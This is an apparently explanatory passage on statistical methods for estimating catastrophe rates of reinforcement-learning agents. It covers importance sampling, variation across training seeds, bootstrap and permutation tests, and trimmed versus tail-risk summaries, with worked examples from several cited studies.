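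Each schedule had only one run, so the variation may come from the schedules or from randomness in the agent. The third run also used a different computer cluster. Because of this variation, Tian and colleagues compare all methods under one shared schedule for each application. This makes the comparison fairer, but the best method on that schedule may not be the best on another.

### Testing dangerous conditions more often

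If researchers know which conditions are dangerous, they can test those conditions more often and correct for it afterwards. This is *importance sampling*. Let x be an episode's starting condition, and let c be 1 if the episode contains a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ)cᵢ, where w(x) = (natural probability of x)/(probability of x in the test).

A condition that appears 50 times as often in the test as in real use gets a weight of 1/50, so the average estimate is still p.

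Suppose 1% of a car's trips are on ice, where it crashes 10% of the time, and that it never crashes on dry roads. Its true rate is 0.1%. An ordinary test of 1,000 trips has a 37% chance of containing no crash. If half the test trips are on ice instead, the researcher expects 50 crashes in 500 icy trips. Each has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is

50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.1%.

The standard error is 0.014 percentage points. An ordinary test would need about 53,000 trips to match it.

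Without the weights, the estimated crash rate in this test would be 5%, which is 50 times the true rate. A search that finds many failures by looking for difficult cases therefore doesn't measure p unless the researcher also knows how common those cases are.

### Learning where to look

Often nobody knows in advance which starting conditions are dangerous. Uesato and colleagues train a neural network to predict the probability f(x) that an agent will fail from starting condition x. A well-trained agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they train the network mostly on failures by earlier, weaker versions of the agent. These failures already occur during training, so researchers only need to save them.

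To find a failure, the method draws 1,000 or 10,000 possible starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk f(x), and repeats until the agent fails. To estimate the failure probability p, it draws conditions from their natural distribution and tests each with probability √f(x). It counts each failure as 1/√f(x) and each non-failure as 0, averages these values over the tests, and multiplies the result by the average of √f(x) over the natural distribution.

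The square root gives the lowest variance if f is correct. It concentrates tests less on high-risk conditions than testing in proportion to f does, because the outcome is still partly random once x is known, so low-risk conditions also need some tests.

The researchers tried this on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid robot, which failed if it fell over. The first two rows below give medians over five agents. The last two give the number of episodes needed for the estimate to be within a factor of three of p in 95% of repeated tests.

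| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure, learned predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate p, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate p, learned predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

Finding one humanoid failure took about three days with random testing. With the predictor, it took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The predictor helps less with estimating p, because an estimate has to cover every way the agent fails, while a search for one failure can focus on a single weakness.

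By the rule of three, random testing would need about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fail at least once. The agent trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, so a random test as long as its training could have found no failures.

The researchers also used both methods to choose the safest of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the results gave no reason to choose one of those 36 over another. The version chosen with the learned predictor was more than three times as reliable as the average version that would be chosen by random testing. The last version was not the safest, because failure rates did not fall steadily during training.

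### What these estimates can miss

Importance sampling is unbiased only if every condition that can cause a catastrophe has some chance of being tested. If the predictor assigns a risk of exactly 0 to a dangerous condition, the researcher never tests it, and the estimate is too low however many episodes they run.

A risk that is merely underestimated causes a less obvious problem. Suppose low sun sometimes blinds the camera of the car in the example, so that it also crashes on 0.1% of dry trips. Its true crash rate is now about 0.2%. In the test with half its trips on ice, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 dry trips ends in a crash, and the estimate is then about 0.1%, half the true rate. Each dry crash has a weight of 1.98 and adds about 0.2 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average but usually too low, and its variance is about the same as that of an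 ordinary test. The square-root rule would put only 9% of the test trips on ice.

The learned predictor also assumes that the final agent fails much like its weaker versions. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if it doesn't. One humanoid agent illustrates the risk, since it passed a simple retest of all the conditions that had caused failures in training but still failed elsewhere. The researchers could confirm their estimates were accurate because they also ran 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. Someone who needs importance sampling usually can't run that many.

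As a precaution, the humanoid's predictor raises its risk estimate for conditions unlike any in its training data, so the method tests them more often. Researchers can also run random tests alongside the guided ones and, if the random tests find several failures, use the estimate from those tests instead. This takes at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone.

Neither precaution helps with conditions missing from the natural distribution itself. The method requires samples of typical starting conditions but not a formula for their probabilities, so a log of real requests could be used for a language-model agent. If the log contains no requests of a certain kind, the estimate omits failures on those requests, even if the agent fails on every one.

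## How much do training seeds change the conclusion?

Tetteh and Fleming trained each of their two learners ten times on the hard setting of MetaDrive, changing only the training seed, and tested every policy for 50 episodes. The table gives the catastrophe rates for the standard safety-constrained learner and the version with the image-based bonus.

| Training seed | Standard | With bonus | Change (points) |
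|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 26% | 24% | −2 |
| 123 | 22% | 10% | −12 |
| 456 | 60% | 18% | −42 |
| 789 | 14% | 40% | +26 |
| 1337 | 34% | 12% | −22 |
| 2024 | 44% | 24% | −20 |
| 2718 | 24% | 20% | −4 |
| 3141 | 26% | 20% | −6 |
| 4242 | 34% | 20% | −14 |
| 5555 | 32% | 6% | −26 |
| Mean | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 |

The catastrophe rates of the standard learner's ten policies range from 14% to 60%. If all ten had the same true rate of 31.6%, luck in the test episodes would give their observed rates a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points. The actual standard deviation is 12.9 points, so some policies really are more dangerous than others.

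Whether variation among seeds matters depends on the claim. A company that plans to release one finished policy needs to know that policy's rate, which it can measure by running more test episodes. A claim that one algorithm is safer than another covers all the policies the algorithms might produce, including those from seeds nobody has run. A million test episodes with seed 456's policy would measure that policy very precisely but provide no information about the others. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of Atari agents, also distinguishes variation among training runs from variation in the scores of a single trained agent.

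### Two sources of error

Suppose a researcher trains K policies and tests each for n episodes. Let pᵢ be the true catastrophe rate of policy i, and let B be the variance of these rates among all the policies the algorithm might produce. Let W be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance of a single episode's 0-or-1 outcome. The variance of the estimated average rate is then

B/K + W/(Kn).

More test episodes shrink only the second term, while more seeds shrink both.

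For the standard learner, the observed rates have a variance of 0.0166. W is about 0.205, so testing each policy for only 50 episodes accounts for 0.205/50 = 0.0041 of that. The remaining 0.0125 is the estimate of B, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 11.2 points between policies. The variance of the average is

0.0125/10 + 0.205/500 = 0.00166,

and its square root, the standard error, is 4.1 points.

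Treating the 500 episodes as independent gives a standard error of √(0.316 × 0.684/500), or 2.1 percentage points. That would be correct if each episode used a newly trained policy. With 50 episodes from each of ten policies, the test is only about as precise as one with 130 independent episodes.

| Policies | Episodes per policy | Total episodes | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 7.4 |
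| 3 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 2.0 |

Three policies with 5,000 episodes each give a less precise answer than ten policies with 50 episodes each, although they use thirty times as many episodes. (These figures leave out the further error from the 50 road layouts that the policies appear to have shared.)

Seeds cost much more than episodes, though. Each of these policies trained for a million steps, while a test episode lasts at most 1,000. For a fixed total number of steps, the variance is lowest when

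n = √(training steps/steps per episode × W/B) = √(1,000 × 16.4) ≈ 128.

Once each policy has had roughly this many episodes, a researcher with more computing time should use it mostly for new seeds. Episode counts near the optimum work nearly as well, so 50 episodes per policy was a reasonable choice.

### Three seeds, opposite conclusions

Many studies use only three seeds. If Tetteh and Fleming had stopped after seeds 42, 123 and 456, they would have found catastrophe rates of 36.0% for the standard learner and 17.3% with the bonus, a reduction of 18.7 points. With seeds 789, 2718 and 3141, the rates would have been 21.3% for the standard learner and 26.7% with the bonus, which would have appeared to increase catastrophes by 5.3 points.

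The second trio was chosen to make the point, so it may not be typical. Of the 120 possible trios from the ten seeds, 12 make the bonus look harmful and three show a tie between the two methods. The other 105 show the correct direction, but the size of the estimated change varies widely, from 30.0 points better to 6.7 points worse across all 120 trios.

Tetteh and Fleming note that the bonus lowered the catastrophe rate for nine of the ten seeds. However, two runs with the same seed number aren't a matched pair, because the learners receive different rewards and soon take different actions and collect different experience. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) treats runs of two algorithms as unpaired for this kind of comparison. The table's two columns have a correlation of −0.29, so there is no sign that seeds that are unlucky for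 one method are also unlucky for the other. A fairer count compares every standard policy with every bonus policy. The bonus policy has the lower rate in 82 of those 100 pairs, the higher rate in 16 and the same rate in two.

### How researchers came to count seeds

Islam, Henderson and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, ran standard algorithms repeatedly, changing only the seed. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the averages of two random groups of five runs could look like results from different algorithms. They also noticed that several published programs included a tool for finding the best seed, which would let a researcher report an algorithm's luckiest run as its normal performance.

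*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) extended this into a broad study of why results were so hard to reproduce, and recommended significance tests. Its demonstration with two groups of five seeds each became well known. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) pointed out that every deep reinforcement learning paper reviewed in that study used five seeds or fewer, as did the study itself.

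Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of those splits will look extreme even if nothing is wrong, so a single striking split is limited evidence of a problem. For the standard learner's ten policies on MetaDrive Hard, splitting them in table order gives averages of 31.2% and 32.0%, while the most uneven split gives 40.8% and 22.4%. In 15 of the 126 splits, the groups differ by at least 12.2 points, the size of the improvement that Tetteh and Fleming reported. With five seeds per method, a gap at least that large would therefore appear about one time in eight even if both groups came from randomly splitting these ten policies.

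Colas and colleagues asked how many seeds a researcher needs to keep such errors rare. The usual answer comes from the same power calculation as for test episodes, with policies in place of episodes. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, then detecting a true difference Δ with 80% power at the 5% level takes about

2 × 2.8² × σ²/Δ²

seeds per method. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in the later training of AI models, applies this to its own measured σ of 5 points. A gain of 5 points needs 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points needs 44, and a gain of 2 points needs 99.

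Catastrophe rates on MetaDrive Hard vary more than that. With standard deviations of 12.9 and 9.4 points for the two learners, detecting a true difference of 5 points would take about 80 seeds per method. Running unlimited test episodes for each policy would only lower this to 58. Detecting a true difference of 12.2 points with 80% power takes 14 seeds per method, and Tetteh and Fleming had ten.

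Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. With ten seeds per method and this much variation, the observed difference must be at least about 10 points to be statistically significant. If the true improvement is 6 points, every significant result will overstate it by at least two-thirds.

### Resampling whole policies

Tetteh and Fleming calculated their intervals with a *seed-level bootstrap*. The procedure has four steps:

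1. From the ten standard policies, draw ten at random, returning each policy to the pool after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Do the same with the ten bonus policies.
3. Record the difference between the two average catastrophe rates.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the differences.

On Hard, the 95% interval runs from −21.8 to −3.2 points. Treating the episodes as independent would have given an interval of about −17.5 to −6.9, little more than half as wide. Both intervals exclude zero, but only the wider one accounts for the chance that ten other seeds would have produced a safer standard learner or a more dangerous learner with the bonus.

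The bootstrap treats the observed policies as the full range of policies the algorithm could produce, which is a poor assumption with three seeds. In the easy setting, for example, the standard policies had catastrophe rates of 20%, 12% and 10%, while the bonus policies had 28%, 50% and 20%. The lowest average the bootstrap can draw for the bonus is 20%, by picking the 20% policy three times, and the highest it can draw for the standard learner is also 20%. No resample can therefore give the bonus a lower average rate, and the two tie in only one of the 729 possible resamples. The interval for the difference, +5.3 to +35.3 points, was thus bound to exclude zero.

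The same thing happens whenever all three results for one method are better than all three for the other. If the two methods are identical, this occurs by chance in 10% of experiments, so a bootstrap interval from three seeds per method excludes zero at least twice as often as it should. An ordinary t-interval, which allows more for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from so few policies, runs from about −8 to +45 points on the easy setting.

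Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested the bootstrap by collecting 200 runs of one algorithm, drawing thousands of small samples from them, and checking how often the samples' intervals contained the value for all 200. Intervals from three runs were too narrow, but ten runs were enough for good ones. They were estimating an overall score across many tasks, drawing runs separately within each task, and they consider the bootstrap less useful for a single task with few runs.

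*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which ten runs were too few. The researchers trained a deep Q-network on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, and compared several kinds of interval with the average of 250 runs. Four of the intervals from ten runs were too optimistic and missed that average. The bootstrap needed about 20 runs to give accurate intervals here.

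### Shuffling the labels

A *permutation test* estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one. If two methods are equivalent, every assignment of their labels to the runs is equally likely.

An example from the FormulaOne racing task is small enough to work through. Tetteh and Fleming trained three policies with the confidence weight on the image bonus and three without it. Their mean costs at the end of training were

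with the weight: 23.15, 44.21, 24.12 (average 30.5)

without it: 53.89, 23.37, 43.23 (average 40.2).

Average cost is nearly 10 lower with the weight, but a difference this large would be common even if the weight did nothing. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six results are labelled "with the weight", and six of them give that group an average of 30.5 or less, so the one-sided p-value is 6/20 = 0.30.

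With three runs per method, there are 20 ways to divide the six runs between two methods. The one-sided p-value from a permutation test therefore can't be lower than 1/20, or 0.05, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. The two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.10. With five runs per method, there are 252 ways to divide the runs, and the lowest possible one-sided p-value is 0.004.

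On the easy setting of MetaDrive, the test can't reach 0.05 because both methods have a policy at 20%. Swapping those two policies changes nothing, so two of the 20 arrangements are as extreme as the observed one, and the one-sided p-value is 0.10. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that three policies per method are too few to establish significance on an exact test, but they still call the increase on Easy "an important adverse result". That seems right, since an average increase of 18.7 points is a good reason to train more policies.

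The evidence for an improvement is stronger in Hard, where a normal approximation to the permutation test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.03. But Tetteh and Fleming tested for a change in the catastrophe rate in four settings (the three MetaDrive settings and the Bullet car task). If the bonus had no effect in any of them, four independent tests would have a 19% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. A strict correction for four tests requires a p-value below 0.0125, which the result in Hard doesn't meet. The improvement there is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the interval alone suggests.

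### Repeating the same experiment

Tetteh and Fleming also repeated one of their experiments by accident, which gives a direct measure of how much a result changes between repetitions. They trained a second set of MetaDrive policies to test a different calibration of the confidence weight, then discovered that the calibration had never taken effect, so they had trained both sets the same way.

| Setting | First set (policies) | Second set (policies) | Gap (points) |
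|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32.7% (3) | 25.2% (5) | −7.5 |
| Medium | 28.0% (5) | 21.2% (5) | −6.8 |
| Hard | 19.4% (10) | 27.6% (5) | +8.2 |

None of these gaps is statistically significant, and they are about as large as we would expect from the variation between seeds, which makes the original result hard to interpret. In that result, the bonus lowered the catastrophe rate on Hard by 12.2 points from the standard learner's 31.6%. With the second set alone, the reduction would have been 4.0 points. Across all 15 bonus policies, the rate is 22.1%, a reduction of 9.5 points.

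The two sets on Hard also share four seed numbers: 42, 123, 456 and 789. Tetteh and Fleming report a gap of 11.5 points between the sets on those four. The first set averages 23.0% on them, so the second must average 34.5%, since an average of 11.5% would require an impossibly high rate for the fifth policy, given the range they report. The standard learner averages 30.5% on the same four seeds. The bonus therefore looks 7.5 points safer than the standard learner in the first set and 4.0 points more dangerous in the second, although the method and seed numbers are the same.

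A training seed may not fix all the randomness of a run. MetaDrive can randomize its traffic at every reset, regardless of the scenario's seed. In five pairs of FormulaOne runs with identical settings, returns differed by as much as 47%, and in four of the pairs one run's cost was at some point more than twice the other's. Another team therefore can't reproduce these policies from the seed numbers alone, but it can still try to reproduce the average and its interval.

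### A comparison that reversed with the baseline

More seeds can't fix an unsuitable comparison. In FormulaOne, Tetteh and Fleming had two versions of the standard learner to compare with the bonus runs. One used the same main training settings as the bonus runs, with 40 passes over the data per update and a small positive starting value for the Lagrange multiplier. The other used 10 passes and a starting value of zero.

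| Learner | Policies | Catastrophe rate | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| With bonus | 5 | 8.0% | 22.1 |
| Standard, matched settings | 2 | 2.5% | 10.7 |
| Standard, unmatched settings | 3 | 18.3% | 108.6 |

(The catastrophe rates come from 20 episodes per policy and the mean costs from 50.)

The bonus lowers the catastrophe rate by 10.3 points compared with the unmatched learner, but raises it by 5.5 points compared with the matched one. The matched learner is the fairer comparison, but it has only two policies, and its 2.5% catastrophe rate comes from one catastrophe in 40 episodes.

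A significance test doesn't detect this problem. For mean cost, the permutation test against the unmatched learner gives a p-value of 1/56, or 0.018, the lowest possible when comparing five policies with three. Against the matched learner, the p-value is 0.90. The first result is good evidence that the two groups of policies differ, but it doesn't show whether the difference comes from the bonus or from the other settings. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the FormulaOne comparison is uninformative about safety.

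One damaged run could also have changed the ranking. In another version of the method, one of three training runs had saved only its untrained starting policy. Including that policy would have raised the version's catastrophe rate from 6.0% to 20.7%. Tetteh and Fleming were right to exclude it, because it wasn't the result of training. But if an algorithm completes training and still produces a policy that bad, the policy should be included in the average.

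### How many seeds CRAX needed

Tomilin and colleagues measured the effect of extra seeds directly. Their simulator can run the full CRAX evaluation on one graphics processor in two weeks, and they estimate that the same evaluation would take close to a year on an older benchmark. They trained all eight methods with 20 seeds on the easiest level of every task. They then calculated the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the mean for different numbers of seeds, and averaged it over methods and over return and cost.

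| Seeds | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% of the mean |
| 3 | about 40% |
| 5 | about 22% |

With three seeds, the intervals around the learning curves overlapped for most of training, so the ranking of the methods was unclear. Tomilin and colleagues found that using more than five seeds helped only a little on most tasks, and they chose ten for their main results.

With five seeds, an interval of ±22% is narrow enough to separate two methods if one has three times the return of the other, but too wide to show that one has a 10% lower cost. That width is an average, and it varies widely between tasks. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. On the hardest tasks it remained near 30% even with 20 seeds, because the agent occasionally failed to learn a useful policy.

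Such occasional failures can also make a small sample look more precise than it is. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the interval from 20, because the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 varied much more. A researcher who added seeds only until the interval looked narrow could have stopped at three, so it is safer to fix the number of seeds in advance.

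Estimating a catastrophe rate may require more seeds than estimating average return. In *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, Yuan (2026) trained policies to choose drug doses in simulated cancer trials. Each policy had to find the highest dose with an acceptable risk of serious side effects. Yuan trained five policies per configuration and tested each on 5,000 simulated trials. One configuration rewarded policies for identifying the right dose and did not penalize side effects. Its policies identified the correct dose in 59.5% of trials, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between seeds, and gave an unsafe dose to 35.8% of patients, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points.

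This is probably because the reward includes no penalty for harming patients. Several ways of running a trial may identify the right dose equally often, and training then doesn't favour the one that harms the fewest patients. A researcher who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the seed hardly mattered.

### The typical policy and the worst one

Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarizing runs with the *interquartile mean* (IQM), which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. One extreme run can change an ordinary mean a lot, especially when there are few runs. It affects the IQM much less, so the IQM varies less when the experiment is repeated.

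For catastrophe rates, the runs that trimming discards may be the ones that matter most. Removing the two lowest and two highest of the standard learner's ten policies on MetaDrive Hard (a quarter from each end, rounded down) drops the rates of 14%, 22%, 44% and 60%. The other six average 29.3%, compared with 31.6% for all ten. The policy that failed in 60% of its episodes no longer affects the result, and wouldn't even if it had failed in all of them. The trimmed average for the bonus policies is 19.0%, so the improvement shrinks from 12.2 to 10.3 percentage points.

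The effect is modest here, but it could be larger elsewhere. Suppose eight out of ten seeds produce policies with a 1% catastrophe rate and the other two produce policies with a 50% rate. The mean is 10.8%, while the trimmed average is 1%. The trimmed average correctly describes the typical policy, but someone who trains a single policy has a one-in-five chance of getting one with the 50% rate.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* discusses the IQM as a proposed way to manage with fewer runs. This is reasonable when the outliers are lucky game scores and the question is which algorithm usually plays better. The IQM suits safety less well, because users need to know if an algorithm occasionally produces a very dangerous policy.

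Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measure bad training runs separately. Their *risk across runs* is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of final performance over training runs, which is the average result of the worst fraction of policies. Another measure applies CVaR to the episodes of one fixed policy. They also measure spread with the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles, but note that this range excludes the tails.

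On MetaDrive Hard, the fifth of standard policies with the highest catastrophe rates average 52%, and the corresponding fifth of bonus policies average 32%. The bonus is 20 points better on this measure, compared with 12.2 on the mean and 10.3 on the trimmed average. But the 52% and 32% figures each average only two policies, and both are probably slightly too high, because bad luck in the test helped put those policies in the worst fifth. Estimating risk across runs takes more seeds than estimating the mean, for the same reason that estimating CVaR over episodes takes more episodes.

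Chan and colleagues applied their reliability measures to five algorithms on simulated robot tasks, with 30 training runs each, and found that the best performers were not always the most reliable. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training and were about equal, but SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training. Both did relatively poorly when the researchers fixed the finished policies and measured how much their results varied.

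A developer who trains ten policies can reduce the danger by testing them all and releasing only the safest. But that policy's test result will overstate its safety, because it was chosen partly for its luck in the test. The best bonus policy on MetaDrive Hard, from seed 5555, had three catastrophes in 50 episodes, or 6%. About two-thirds of the variance in the bonus policies' observed rates reflects real differences between them, and the rest is luck, so the best estimate of this policy's true rate is about 11%. To measure that rate without the selection bias, the developer would have to test the policy again on new episodes.
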